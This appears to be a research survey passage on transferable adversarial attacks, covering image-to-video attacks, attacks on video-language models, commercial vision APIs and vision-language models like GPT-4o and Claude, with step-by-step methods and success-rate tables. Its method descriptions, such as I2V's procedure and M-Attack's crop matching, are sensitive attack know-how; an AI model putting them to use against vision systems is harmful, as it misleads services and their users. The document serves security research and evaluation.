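An action-recognition network takes a video clip, often 32 frames long, and names the action in it, such as "blowing glass" or "moving furniture". The two usual datasets are Kinetics-400, with about 240,000 videos of 400 human actions, and UCF-101, with 13,320 videos of 101 actions. ImageNet's categories are mostly objects and animals, so the labels change along with the task.

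The network also has to combine information across frames. A filter in an image network might cover 3 by 3 pixels, while a 3D filter might cover the same patch in three successive frames, so it can respond to a moving edge. Other networks use temporal attention, which compares patches from different frames.

The experiments below mostly use three designs, each with a 3D ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 backbone. Non-local networks add an attention-like operation that links distant frames. SlowFast has one pathway for appearance and another, at a higher frame rate, for motion. The Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN) combines features from several layers to recognise actions at different speeds.

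### Perturbing one frame at a time

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, introduced the Image To Video attack (I2V), which uses no video model. It minimises BIA's cosine loss at a middle layer of an ImageNet classifier, but it optimises each frame of the clip separately instead of training a generator:

1. It records the surrogate's activations for the unaltered frame.
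2. It adds 0.01 to every pixel value, on the 0–255 scale, because the loss has no gradient at the unaltered frame.
3. It takes 60 steps with the Adam optimiser to turn the activations away from the recorded ones.
4. It clips the result to a budget of 16 and moves on to the next frame.
5. It puts the altered frames back in their original order.

The attack can alter all 4.8 million pixel values in a clip of 32 frames at 224 by 224 pixels, but its loss does not account for motion.

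### How similar are image and video features?

Wei and colleagues justify the attack by the similarity between image and video networks. They averaged the activations of both kinds of network over 400 Kinetics videos and compared them. In the supplement, they report cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.38 for unaltered videos, depending on the networks and layers. Of the four image classifiers, ResNet-101 was consistently the most similar to the video networks, and it was also the best surrogate.

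These values are low and hard to interpret without the cosine between unrelated features for comparison. The cosine between non-negative activations is always at least 0, and channel 40 in one network need not respond to the same pattern as channel 40 in another.

Running the attack gives more direct evidence. As its steps lowered the cosine similarity between original and altered features in an image network, the similarity in SlowFast-101 and TPN-101 fell too, and the two curves had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. But any two curves that fall steadily over 60 steps will correlate strongly, even if one falls much less than the other, so the success rates on the victim models are better evidence than either comparison of features.

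### Success on each video network

Wei and colleagues tested one video per class that all six victims had classified correctly, or 400 videos from Kinetics-400 and 101 from UCF-101. The table gives the share of these videos that each victim misclassified after the attack. DR is dispersion reduction, which makes a layer's activations more uniform. The ensemble version of I2V minimises the sum of the cosines on four surrogates (AlexNet, ResNet-101, SqueezeNet and VGG-16), while the other columns use ResNet-101 alone.

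| Victim | Kinetics: DR | Kinetics: I2V | Kinetics: I2V, ensemble | UCF: DR | UCF: I2V | UCF: I2V, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local-101 | 25.5% | 56.3% | 65.0% | 14.9% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Non-local-50 | 37.3% | 64.5% | 72.3% | 23.8% | 60.4% | 76.2% |
| SlowFast-101 | 49.0% | 74.8% | 79.8% | 18.8% | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| SlowFast-50 | 52.3% | 77.0% | 76.5% | 27.7% | 57.4% | 62.4% |
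| TPN-101 | 41.5% | 87.3% | 85.8% | 15.8% | 61.4% | 52.5% |
| TPN-50 | 42.8% | 90.3% | 88.0% | 20.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| Average | 41.4% | 75.0% | 77.9% | 20.3% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

The ensemble averaged only about 3 points higher than ResNet-101 alone, and did worse on TPN-101. Its main benefit is that the attacker does not have to guess which surrogate is best. With VGG-16, I2V averaged only 55.3% on Kinetics-400 and 35.8% on UCF-101. ResNet-101 probably did better partly because the victim models have ResNet backbones.

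The paper has no noise baseline. However, one of the weakest attacks in the supplement, computed on video models with the same budget, fooled victim models with other designs on only 5% to 16% of videos. This suggests noise would account for a small part of I2V's success.

Attacks made on a video model were not always stronger than attacks made on image models. On Kinetics-400, a plain iterative attack on a video network fooled video models with other architectures on 11% to 18% of videos, and a single large step fooled them on 41% to 59%. TAP, which combines a classification loss with feature distance, reached 44% to 63%. Wei and colleagues then strengthened these attacks with ILAF, a second stage that enlarges the disturbance at a middle layer. The image ensemble still beat most of the strengthened attacks, except on Kinetics-400 when TPN-101 was the surrogate. Wei and colleagues suggest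 that TPN-101 captures motion well and that Kinetics videos contain more motion, so attacking this network can disrupt information that an image classifier lacks.

### Attacks that use neighbouring frames

Wang, Guo and Wang (2023) objected in *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos* that I2V treats a video as an unordered set of pictures. Their attack still uses an image classifier but changes the loss in two ways.

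The "global" part blends pairs of frames. It averages two frames from the clip and their two perturbations, and then minimises the cosine between the features of the blended originals and those of the blended altered frames. If a pixel changes by +16 in one frame and −16 in the other, the changes cancel in the blend, so the loss favours perturbations that work together. The "local" part targets the similarity between successive frames:

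$$\mathcal{L}_{local}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\cos\big(g_l(x^i+\delta^i),\ g_l(x^{i+1}+\delta^{i+1})\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of frames, $x^i$ and $\delta^i$ are the $i$-th frame and its perturbation, and $g_l$ gives the surrogate's activations at layer $l$. Adjacent frames normally produce very similar activations. Minimising this term makes them differ, which should disrupt a victim model that relies on smooth change between frames. The attack adds the term to the blending loss with a weight of 0.01.

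Wang and colleagues reran I2V with the same victim designs, training scheme and budget to make the comparison fair. The table shows success rates with the ensemble of four surrogates.

| Victim | Kinetics: I2V | Kinetics: global–local | UCF: I2V | UCF: global–local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local-101 | 66.5% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Non-local-50 | 73.5% | 79.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| SlowFast-101 | 80.3% | 83.8% | 53.5% | 67.3% |
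| SlowFast-50 | 76.3% | 80.5% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| TPN-101 | 87.8% | 86.5% | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| TPN-50 | 88.8% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Average | 78.8% | 82.3% | 68.2% | 72.6% |

The average gain of 3 to 4 points is modest. On UCF-101, the two papers' results for I2V differ by up to 9 points on a single victim, so small differences there are weak evidence. The gain was larger with VGG-16 alone, which raised the average on Kinetics-400 from 56.4% to 69.5%. Most of this came from blending, which reached 66.0% without the local term, while the local term reached 58.8% without blending. With ResNet-101 on UCF-101, the local term helped more than blending. The evidence that breaking up motion is what fools the victims is therefore mixed.

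Wang and colleagues also compared image and video surrogates on Kinetics-400. With the video model TPN-101 as the surrogate, TAP with ILAF succeeded on 82.6% of videos. With the image classifier DenseNet-121, I2V succeeded on 81.7% and the global–local attack on 84.0%. An attacker with only an image classifier did about as well as one with a good video surrogate.

### One pattern for every video

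Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to make a universal perturbation for videos. The perturbation has 32 frames, and the attack updates one frame per photograph, so each frame gets about 312 updates in a single pass. One loss term pushes the perturbed photograph's features away from those of the original with random noise added. Another pushes apart the features produced by adding neighbouring frames of the perturbation to the same photograph.

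With ResNet-101 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, the pattern's success rate averaged 79.3% across six Kinetics-400 victim models, ranging from 67.0% on Non-local-101 to 93.5% on TPN-50. A universal version of I2V averaged 65.9%. On UCF-101, the pattern averaged 52.0% and the universal version of I2V averaged 30.5%.

The Kinetics figures may overstate the damage. Kim and colleagues define success as the share of altered videos that the victim model misclassifies, and their victim models averaged 71.4% accuracy on unaltered Kinetics videos. If the count includes videos that the models already got wrong, the success rate would be about 29% even without an attack. The gap between the two patterns is more reliable than the rates.

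*GCMA* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed pattern with a perturbation generator. According to *ReToMe-VA* (2024), the generator was trained on ImageNet, with a module that imitates random motion and a loss for consistency over time. *Cross-Modal Transferable Image-to-Video Attack on Video Quality Metrics* (2025) extends the approach to networks that rate a video's visual quality.

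### Did the victims start from ImageNet weights?

Developers can build a video network by "inflating" an image classifier, which means copying its 2D filters along the time axis to make 3D ones. A victim model built this way would inherit weights from ImageNet, so attacks made on ImageNet surrogates would transfer to it more easily.

Wei and colleagues say they trained their victim models from scratch on Kinetics-400 and then fine-tuned them on UCF-101, and Wang and colleagues used the same training scheme. If so, transfer to the Kinetics victims did not depend on inherited ImageNet weights. The I2V results on Kinetics-400 fit this account. A victim inflated from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 should be especially vulnerable to a ResNet-101 surrogate, but I2V fooled the ResNet-50 version of all three designs more often than the ResNet-101 version. Kim and colleagues downloaded their Kinetics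 victims from a public library, so those may have been initialized differently.

All of these victim models are 3D convolutional networks. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that the I2V line of work has also targeted video transformers. The detailed results for victims with transformer encoders come from a different task, video question answering.

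### Video-language models

A video-language model passes sampled frames through an image encoder and feeds the result to a language model, which answers in words. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, attacked four such models with a perturbation budget of 16, using only image-language models as surrogates. Their attack, I2V-MLLM, picks 30% of the frames and disturbs both the encoder's features, averaged over time and over space, and the output of the projector, which connects the encoder to the language model. It also pushes the projector's output away from a caption built from the question and its correct answer. Using the question alone, as an attacker who doesn't know the answer would have to, lowered average success by only about 1 point.

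The table gives the victim models' accuracy on the MSVD-QA question set. The third column shows each victim's lowest accuracy under any attack computed on one of the other three video-language models.

| Victim | Unaltered | Attack from another video-language model | I2V, CLIP surrogate | I2V-MLLM, BLIP-2 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.9% | 58.9% | 51.5% | 34.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.0% | 41.0% | 43.6% | 29.3% |
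| VideoChat | 60.2% | 59.1% | 49.6% | 26.1% |
| Video-LLaMA | 53.8% | 50.8% | 46.5% | 17.1% |

Attacks computed on video-language models hardly transferred, while those computed on the image-language surrogate considerably degraded all four victim models. The effect was greatest on Video-LLaMA and VideoChat, probably in part because both build on components from BLIP-2.

Huang and colleagues instead emphasise the share of originally correct answers that become wrong, which averaged 58.0% on this set. Accuracy is a more reliable measure because these models' answers vary even without an attack. On a second question set, an attack developed on Chat-UniVi made 32.3% of Video-LLaMA's correct answers wrong, yet Video-LLaMA's overall accuracy rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.2%.

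The altered videos also made the models worse at captioning, a task the attack was not designed for. In tests by Huang and colleagues, caption scores on a 100-point scale fell from 54.2 to 7.0 for VideoChat and from 62.0 to 38.0 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video.

*CAVALRY-V* (2025) trains a generator to attack video-language models and reports an average improvement of 22.8% over the next best attack. The attack works less well on questions that the language model can answer from stored knowledge without the video. The 2026 work on transferable attacks targets models that describe driving scenes and measures how much the meaning of the description changes.

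### Missed frames and compression

I2V and the global–local attack perturb every frame of the clip that the victim processes. An attacker who does not know which frames a victim samples may miss some of them. When Huang and colleagues altered only the selected 30% of frames, average success was 32.7%. Copying each perturbation to the frames that follow it, up to the next selected frame, raised this to 58.0%. Copying also worked better than moving the perturbation along with the objects or interpolating between frames. Kim and colleagues' pattern worked about equally well when they shifted it by one to eight frames, so it does not have to start at a particular moment.

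Neither Wei and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested whether the perturbation survives compression. Video formats save space by storing many frames as changes from their neighbours and discarding fine detail. A perturbation that differs from frame to frame takes more data to store this way, and the local term of the global–local attack and the pattern of Kim and colleagues both encourage such differences. JPEG compression did not protect the detector RetinaNet in the experiments of Naseer and colleagues, but JPEG compresses each picture separately. The published success rates therefore apply to altered frames passed directly to the network, and the attacks might work less well on uploaded or streamed video.

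## How do commercial cloud vision services respond?

Perturbed images mislead commercial vision services, but the reported rates depend heavily on what researchers count as a wrong answer. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested four image-labelling services with a perturbation budget of about 25 and found that the average attack misled them on only 6% to 23% of images. Studies of vision-language models, which answer in sentences, report rates above 90% for some models. One attack from these studies succeeds on 95% of images by its loosest measure and 13% by its strictest.

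### Why a service is hard to measure

A cloud service returns an answer without revealing its network or training images. Amazon, for example, says it has access to billions of images a day and keeps learning from new data. A service may also shrink, crop or recompress a picture before its network processes it. An unexpected image size alone removed much of the flower attack's effect on image search.

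The answers are also hard to score, because a service returns several labels from a very long list, each with a confidence score. Mao and colleagues show a photograph of a baseball that AWS Rekognition, Amazon's image service, labelled "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). All three are reasonable, but scoring only the top label would count "Sports" as an error.

Researchers have handled this in three ways:

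- They judge the returned labels by eye.
- They treat the service's answer for the unaltered image as correct and count any departure from it.
- They write a dictionary of acceptable labels for each class and ignore labels below a confidence threshold.

These rules can give different results for the same answer. Suppose an attack changes the labels for the baseball to "Ball" (88%), "Sports" (86%) and "Baseball" (45%). The attack succeeds if we compare top labels, but fails if we use a dictionary that accepts "Sports". It succeeds if the dictionary accepts only "Baseball" with a threshold of 50%, although the service still returns "Baseball" as a label.

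Providers also update their services, and users often do not know how an update affects results on their own data. In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same benchmark data to commercial services at intervals between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed in more than 60% of 63 combinations of service and dataset. Performance of Google's image service fell by 1% on one photograph collection and rose by 3.7% on another.

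A service's individual answers can change much more than its overall accuracy. On recordings of spoken digits, the accuracy of IBM's speech service rose by 4% in a year, while 20.6% of its predictions changed. Microsoft's speech service became about 30% more confident as its accuracy fell slightly, so the meaning of a fixed confidence threshold can change. Services that recognise emotions in faces hardly changed. If a service is updated between the runs on unaltered and altered images, the measured effect of the alterations includes the effect of the update.

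### Clarifai, judged by eye

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked Clarifai, a commercial image classifier whose labels differ from ImageNet's. They started with 100 ImageNet photographs that five standard classifiers all labelled correctly, and they judged Clarifai's labels for these photographs to be correct as well. They then submitted 400 altered versions, 200 targeted and 200 non-targeted. For each type, they made 100 images using VGG-16 alone and 100 using four networks together.

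Most of the untargeted images misled Clarifai, but Liu and colleagues give no percentage. The table shows the targeted results.

| Surrogate | Labels unrelated to the photograph | Labels close to the chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks | 76% | 18% |

In one example, they altered a photograph of a pug to be classified as "sea lion", and Clarifai's labels included "sea seal" and "ocean". The pattern resembles their laboratory results, in which targeted images made with VGG-16 alone produced the chosen label on other ImageNet classifiers 1% to 2% of the time, while images made with the same four networks produced it on ResNet-152, a fifth network, 38% of the time.

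Liu and colleagues describe their scoring as "a subjective measure". Someone who knows the target may recognise it in a vague list of labels. The printed examples also list the rarest labels first, which favours specific words over the labels Clarifai was most confident about.

The perturbations were large by later standards. Their average root-mean-square size was about 24 for VGG-16 and 31 for the four networks, while a perturbation with a budget of 16 cannot have a root-mean-square size above 16. Liu and colleagues tested Gaussian noise for comparison only on the ImageNet classifiers, where it did much less damage than their attacks and never produced the target label. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the 18%, but it might account for part of the 57% and 76%.

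### Four tasks on Google Cloud Vision

In 2019, Jia and colleagues tested dispersion reduction (DR), which makes a middle layer's activations more uniform, on four Google Cloud Vision tasks. They used 100 images from each dataset, a perturbation budget of 16, and VGG-16 or ResNet-152 as the surrogate. They treated the service's output for each unaltered image as correct, so unaltered images score 100 on every task.

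The table shows the scores after the attack for three of the tasks. Text reading has two scores, one for finding the text and one for reading the words. MI-FGSM and DIM are the iterative classification attacks that the later dispersion reduction paper also used for comparison.

| Surrogate | Attack | Top label | Objects, mAP | Finding text, average precision | Words read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
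| VGG-16 | MI-FGSM | 41% | 42.6 | 38.2 | 15.9% |
| VGG-16 | DIM | 39% | 36.5 | 29.9 | 16.1% |
| VGG-16 | DR | 23% | 32.9 | 20.9 | 4.1% |
| ResNet-152 | MI-FGSM | 37% | 41.0 | 40.4 | 17.4% |
| ResNet-152 | DIM | 49% | 46.7 | 34.2 | 15.1% |
| ResNet-152 | DR | 25% | 33.3 | 34.6 | 9.5% |

The attacks also lowered the accuracy of the service's explicit-content detection.

Dispersion reduction did the most damage in seven of the eight comparisons in the table. The exception was hiding text with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, where DIM was slightly better. All the attacks did severe damage, including those whose loss is defined only on ImageNet classes. Jia and colleagues report no noise baseline, so it is unclear how much of this damage any perturbation with a budget of 16 would cause. Word reading fell to about 16% even under the weaker attacks, which suggests that it is sensitive to perturbations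 in general.

The scoring rule probably inflates the effect on labels. If "dog" and "mammal" have nearly equal confidence, a tiny change can reverse their order, which counts as an error. With 100 images, each label score has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 points. Chen and colleagues later recorded changes in Google's image service between 2020 and 2022, so these scores are for an older version of it.

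### 36,000 images on four platforms

Mao and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud) and Baidu Cloud. They trained surrogate models on ten ImageNet classes with about 500 images each. The surrogates varied in architecture, depth, pretraining and the treatment of their training images. The researchers combined these surrogates with nine attacks to get 180 settings, and used each setting to alter the same 200 photographs.

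The largest allowed change to a pixel value was 0.1 on a 0–1 scale, or about 25 on the 0–255 scale. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the noise was visible and call the experiment a stress test.

The researchers scored the answers with a dictionary for each service, which they wrote after inspecting its answers to the unaltered images. They ignored labels below 50% confidence for Google and AWS and below 10% for Aliyun and Baidu, which give many labels low scores. An image counts as misclassified if no acceptable label passes the threshold. It counts as matched if the answer includes the wrong label that the surrogate gave the altered image. An answer can contain both the right label and the matching wrong one.

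A dictionary that leaves out acceptable labels raises the misclassification rate and lowers the matching rate, while one that accepts too many does the opposite. The study's dictionary accepted "sports" for baseball, for example, so it may have hidden some errors. However, the misclassification rate also includes any photograph that the service would have got wrong without an attack.

The first two columns of results are averages over all settings with a ResNet surrogate. The last column comes from a separate test with random patterns.

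| Service | Misclassified | Matched | Misclassified with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Mao and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the services, since they cover ten classes and depend on a hand-made dictionary. The thresholds also affect the comparison. In a second task, classifying faces as male or female, average error rates on AWS, Baidu and Aliyun ranged from about 3% to 12%.

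Each random pattern changed every pixel value by the full budget, up or down at random, and was redrawn up to 1,000 times until it fooled a surrogate. These patterns used no gradients, yet they misled every service more often than the average attack did, partly because the average includes attacks designed to find very small changes.

The one-step gradient attack is a fairer comparison for the random patterns, because it also changes nearly every value by the full budget. Summing the coefficients of Mao and colleagues' regression gives this attack misclassification rates of about 31% on Google, 27% on Baidu, 15% on AWS and 14% on Aliyun, with ResNet surrogates trained from scratch. The random patterns had higher rates on all four. In a separate regression for VGG surrogates, the one-step attack with VGG-16 was about 5 to 13 percentage points above the random patterns. These sums are rough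 estimates, but they suggest that much of the misclassification at this budget came from the size of the perturbation. The selection step helped the random patterns somewhat, so plain noise would have caused less misclassification.

### Which laboratory findings held

Mao and colleagues compared their results with earlier findings from experiments on local models.

| Laboratory finding | Result on the commercial services |
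|---|---|
| One-step attacks transfer better than plain iterative ones | Held |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Held only in part, as 3% to 10% of images matched the surrogate's wrong label |
| Simpler surrogates transfer better | Did not hold for objects: VGG-16 beat shallower and deeper VGG networks by about 8 points, and ResNet depth made no clear difference |
| VGG surrogates transfer much better than others | Did not hold, as no family was consistently best |
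| A larger gap between the surrogate's raw scores for the wrong class and its closest rival improves transfer | Did not hold in many cases, but a larger gap between the two probabilities did go with better transfer |

Pretraining the surrogate on ImageNet lowered the misclassification rate by about 2 points and raised the matching rate by a similar amount. If pretraining simply made the surrogate more like the services, both rates should have risen. Mao and colleagues therefore doubt that "similarity" between two models is well defined.

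Mao and colleagues found an advantage for one-step attacks, but the iterative attacks they tested lacked momentum and other later improvements. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding momentum was enough to put the iterative attack ahead of the one-step attack (38.3% against 30.3%, averaged over all the classifiers and defences they tested), and a later iterative method called GRA averaged 67.9%. The results from Mao and colleagues therefore do not show that one-step attacks are the strongest against commercial services.

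The misclassification rate had a correlation above 0.8 with the perturbation's total (Euclidean) length, but at most 0.41 with its largest single change. The budget limits only the largest change, so attacks with the same budget can differ in strength because some change the image more overall.

### When the answer is free text

Vision-language models such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini reply in text to questions about images. Attacks on them are usually targeted, meaning that they alter one picture, such as a landscape, so that the model describes another, such as a child eating cake. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which matches random crops of the altered image to the target picture in the embedding spaces of three public CLIP models.

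The researchers tested the attack on 100 photographs with a perturbation budget of 16 and scored the replies in two ways. For the similarity score, the victim model describes both the altered image and the target picture, and a language model rates how similar the descriptions are. A rating above 0.3 counts as success. For the keyword score, the researchers wrote several keywords for each target picture, and GPT-4o checked which of them matched the description of the altered image. With the keywords "kid", "eating" and "cake", the description "a child in a garden" matches one of three, which passes the loosest threshold (a quarter of the keywords) but not the stricter ones.

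| Victim | Similarity above 0.3 | A quarter of keywords | Half of keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

The "over 90%" in the paper's title applies only to the OpenAI models under the loosest scoring, but the effect is still real. AttackVLM, an older attack with the same perturbation budget, succeeded on GPT-4o 2% of the time when scored by similarity and 8% when matching a quarter of the keywords counted as success. Those rates roughly indicate how often a match occurs by accident.

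Lowering the perturbation budget from 16 to 8 and then 4 reduced similarity success from 95% to 82% and 26% on GPT-4o, and from 29% to 5% and 1% on Claude 3.5. The researchers used a smaller step size for Claude 3.5 than for the other models. An attacker with no feedback from the victim model could not tune the step size to each model.

The targeted scores also miss some damage. When earlier attacks failed to produce the target description, the models often gave vague answers such as "blurry" or "abstract". With AnyAttack, this happened in 13% of failures on GPT-4o and 76% on Gemini 2.0.

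*ADVEDM* (2025), an attack that tries to control finer details of what a model reports, was less effective against commercial models. In tests of two versions on 100 COCO images with a perturbation budget of 16, success rates against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 were about 20% and 30% lower than when the attacker had partial knowledge of the victim model.

### How far to trust the judge

Small changes in scoring can produce very different success rates for the same attack. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reran M-Attack on Claude 3.5, following the original protocol and also using three CLIP surrogates. It reports that M-Attack fooled the model on 52% of images but reached the target on only 7%, whereas Li and colleagues had reported 29% when scoring by similarity. The 52% and 29% may therefore reflect different definitions of success. *SGHA-Attack* reports that its own attack fooled the model on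 67% of images and reached the target on 26%.

Other studies use a narrower question. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), the model is prompted to reply "[match]" or "[mismatch]" for an image and a text, and a program searches the reply for "[mismatch]", which removes the judge's discretion. However, the attack alters the text as well as the image, so the rate does not measure image perturbations alone. The count also leaves out empty replies. The commercial services offer no setting that fixes their randomness, so a repeated test may give a different rate.

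Researchers who use a language model as the judge need to check its scores against human judgments. Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of the keyword results by hand, but GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models attacked. *VisInject* (2026) uses a DeepSeek model to score separately how much the altered image changed the answer and whether the answer contains the content the attacker wanted. The prompt identifies which answer came from the altered image, which could lead the judge to find more influence than a reader without that information would.

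The check on that judge used 110 pairs of answers, which Claude Opus 4.7 labelled without seeing the judge's scores. The two models agreed well enough to pass the paper's thresholds. The paper calls Claude Opus 4.7 a "human-equivalent" labeller, but agreement between two language models does not rule out shared errors. Ten of the pairs were hand-picked examples of successful injection, because such cases would otherwise have been extremely rare in the sample.

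### Newer models reverse the order

The models attacked in the 2025 experiments are now several generations old. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested M-Attack and an improved version on current models. They found that the original attack's gradients were almost unrelated from one crop to the next, so the improved version averages the gradients from several crops at each step.

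| Attack | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 97% | 60% | 61% |

In 2025, M-Attack succeeded far more often on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's, but on the 2026 models the order is reversed. The two papers may score replies slightly differently, but this could explain the reversal only if the difference favoured one provider's models. A provider's earlier results are therefore a poor guide to its next model. The cause is unknown, because neither company discloses how its model's vision component changed between versions.

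## Why do perturbations transfer across domains at all?

A perturbation can transfer from one network to another only if the two have something in common. Researchers have proposed four candidates: early-layer features, sensitivity to certain spatial frequencies, reliance on texture, and faint patterns that help predict labels. These explanations overlap, and several may hold at once, but they make different predictions.

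| Explanation | What surrogate and victim share | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Early features | Layers that respond to edges, colours and simple patterns | Attacks on early layers reach more distant datasets than attacks on late layers |
| Frequency | Sensitivity to fine detail | Removing fine detail from a perturbation removes most of the transfer |
| Texture | Reliance on surface patterns | Images rich in texture produce stronger attacks, and victims that rely on shape resist them |
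| Predictive but fragile features | Faint patterns that go with the same labels in both training sets | Transfer weakens as the datasets grow apart, and victims tend to make the same errors |

Naseer and colleagues explain transfer differently in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. Their loss compares the surrogate's scores before and after the perturbation, and they argue that this teaches the generator a "contrastive" signal that does not depend on the kind of image it was trained on. Their explanation does not identify what the surrogate and target networks share. The comparison is not essential either, since Nakka and Salzmann found that GAP, which lacks it, did about as well as Naseer and colleagues' method, CDA, with three of five surrogates. The small margin over noise with an X-ray surrogate suggests that the signal does depend on the domain.

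### Shared early features

Image networks almost always learn edge detectors and colour blobs in their first layer, whatever their task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how far up the network this generality extends. They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two groups of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other group's classes. As a control, they repeated this with the copied and new layers trained on the same group.

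One or two copied layers worked almost as well as the original ones. Copying the third layer as well reduced accuracy slightly, and copying layers four to seven reduced it more. The control also lost accuracy in the middle layers, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and the new upper layers could not relearn that adaptation. At layers six and seven, most of the loss came from features that had specialised in the classes they were trained on.

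Features also transferred less well between less similar classes. When Yosinski and colleagues separated man-made from natural objects, copying the first seven layers reduced accuracy by 25%, compared with 8% for random groups. The copied features still worked far better than random filters, which reduced accuracy to near chance when used in three or more layers.

This experiment shows that early features are useful for other classes, but not that one perturbation corrupts those features in two separately trained networks. It also used only ImageNet photographs.

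Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction about layers by training BIA's generator against layers of different depths. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, a shallow layer (Conv2_3) gave the strongest attack on the small-image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN). A middle layer (Conv3_8) worked best against the bird, car and aircraft classifiers, and a deep layer (Conv5_3) against other ImageNet classifiers. They concluded that low-level features are more similar across domains and that high-level features are more domain-specific.

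The early-feature explanation predicts this order, but the order could also come from the low resolution of the small images and the ImageNet weights that the bird, car and aircraft classifiers probably started from.

The benefit of using a middle layer can depend on the surrogate model, as a comparison of BIA with CDA, whose loss uses class scores, shows. With ResNet-152, BIA lowered the small-image victims' average accuracy to 64.59%, against 65.92% for CDA. With DenseNet-169, BIA was slightly weaker than CDA (66.73% against 65.14%). Almost all of BIA's advantage on small images came from the two VGG surrogates.

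The same happened when Zhang and colleagues used a bird classifier as the surrogate and trained both generators on bird photographs. The two methods differed by at most 1 point on the four small-image datasets, but on cars, aircraft and ImageNet, BIA lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 points more than the other method. Middle-layer features therefore seem to be common to networks for large photographs, but not to image networks in general.

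### Frequency

Any image is a sum of waves of brightness. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. Suppose a perturbation adds +10 and −10 to alternate pixels along a row, the highest frequency possible. A blur that gives each pixel half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's turns +10 into 5 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, so the pattern disappears. If the perturbation instead adds +10 to the left half of the row and −10 to the right half, the blur changes only the two values where the halves meet.

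Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured which waves disturb a classifier. They added one wave at a time to an image $X$:

$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a single wave with Euclidean norm 1, and $i$ and $j$ determine its frequency and direction. The sign $r$ is +1 or −1 at random, and $v$ sets the strength. Plotting the error rate for every wave gives a map of the network's sensitivity.

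Normally trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were highly sensitive to perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made the network much more robust to high-frequency perturbations but somewhat less robust to the lowest-frequency ones. This fits the finding by Naseer and colleagues that blurring the generator's output strengthened attacks on hardened ImageNet classifiers, although those classifiers had undergone a different form of adversarial training.

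These waves were strong. On ImageNet, $v$ was 15.7 with pixel values from 0 to 1, which is a maximum change of about 25 on the 0–255 scale if $v$ applies to each colour channel. Some waves of that size reduced accuracy to below 30%, and some about one and a half times as strong reduced it to below 10%. Making them requires no surrogate, so some of the success of large-budget attacks may come from fine patterns in general rather than from the surrogate.

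Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations computed on an ordinary network were spread about evenly across frequencies. Natural images are concentrated in low frequencies, so the perturbations had relatively more fine detail than the images. Perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network were lower in frequency and resembled natural images. Yin and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "not strictly a high frequency phenomenon", and that removing fine detail, as JPEG compression does, should not be expected to stop an attack. They examined each perturbation only on the network it was computed on, so their results don't show which part of a perturbation transfers.

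Zhang and colleagues' tables allow a rough test of that, because they ran CDA both as usual and with a three-pixel blur of the generator's output. The table averages the victim models' accuracy over the four ImageNet surrogates.

| Victim's dataset | Unaltered | CDA | CDA, blurred | Share of the damage that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 70.6% | 86.5% | 31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 39.6% | 58.3% | 46% |
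| STL-10 | 77.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% | 65% |
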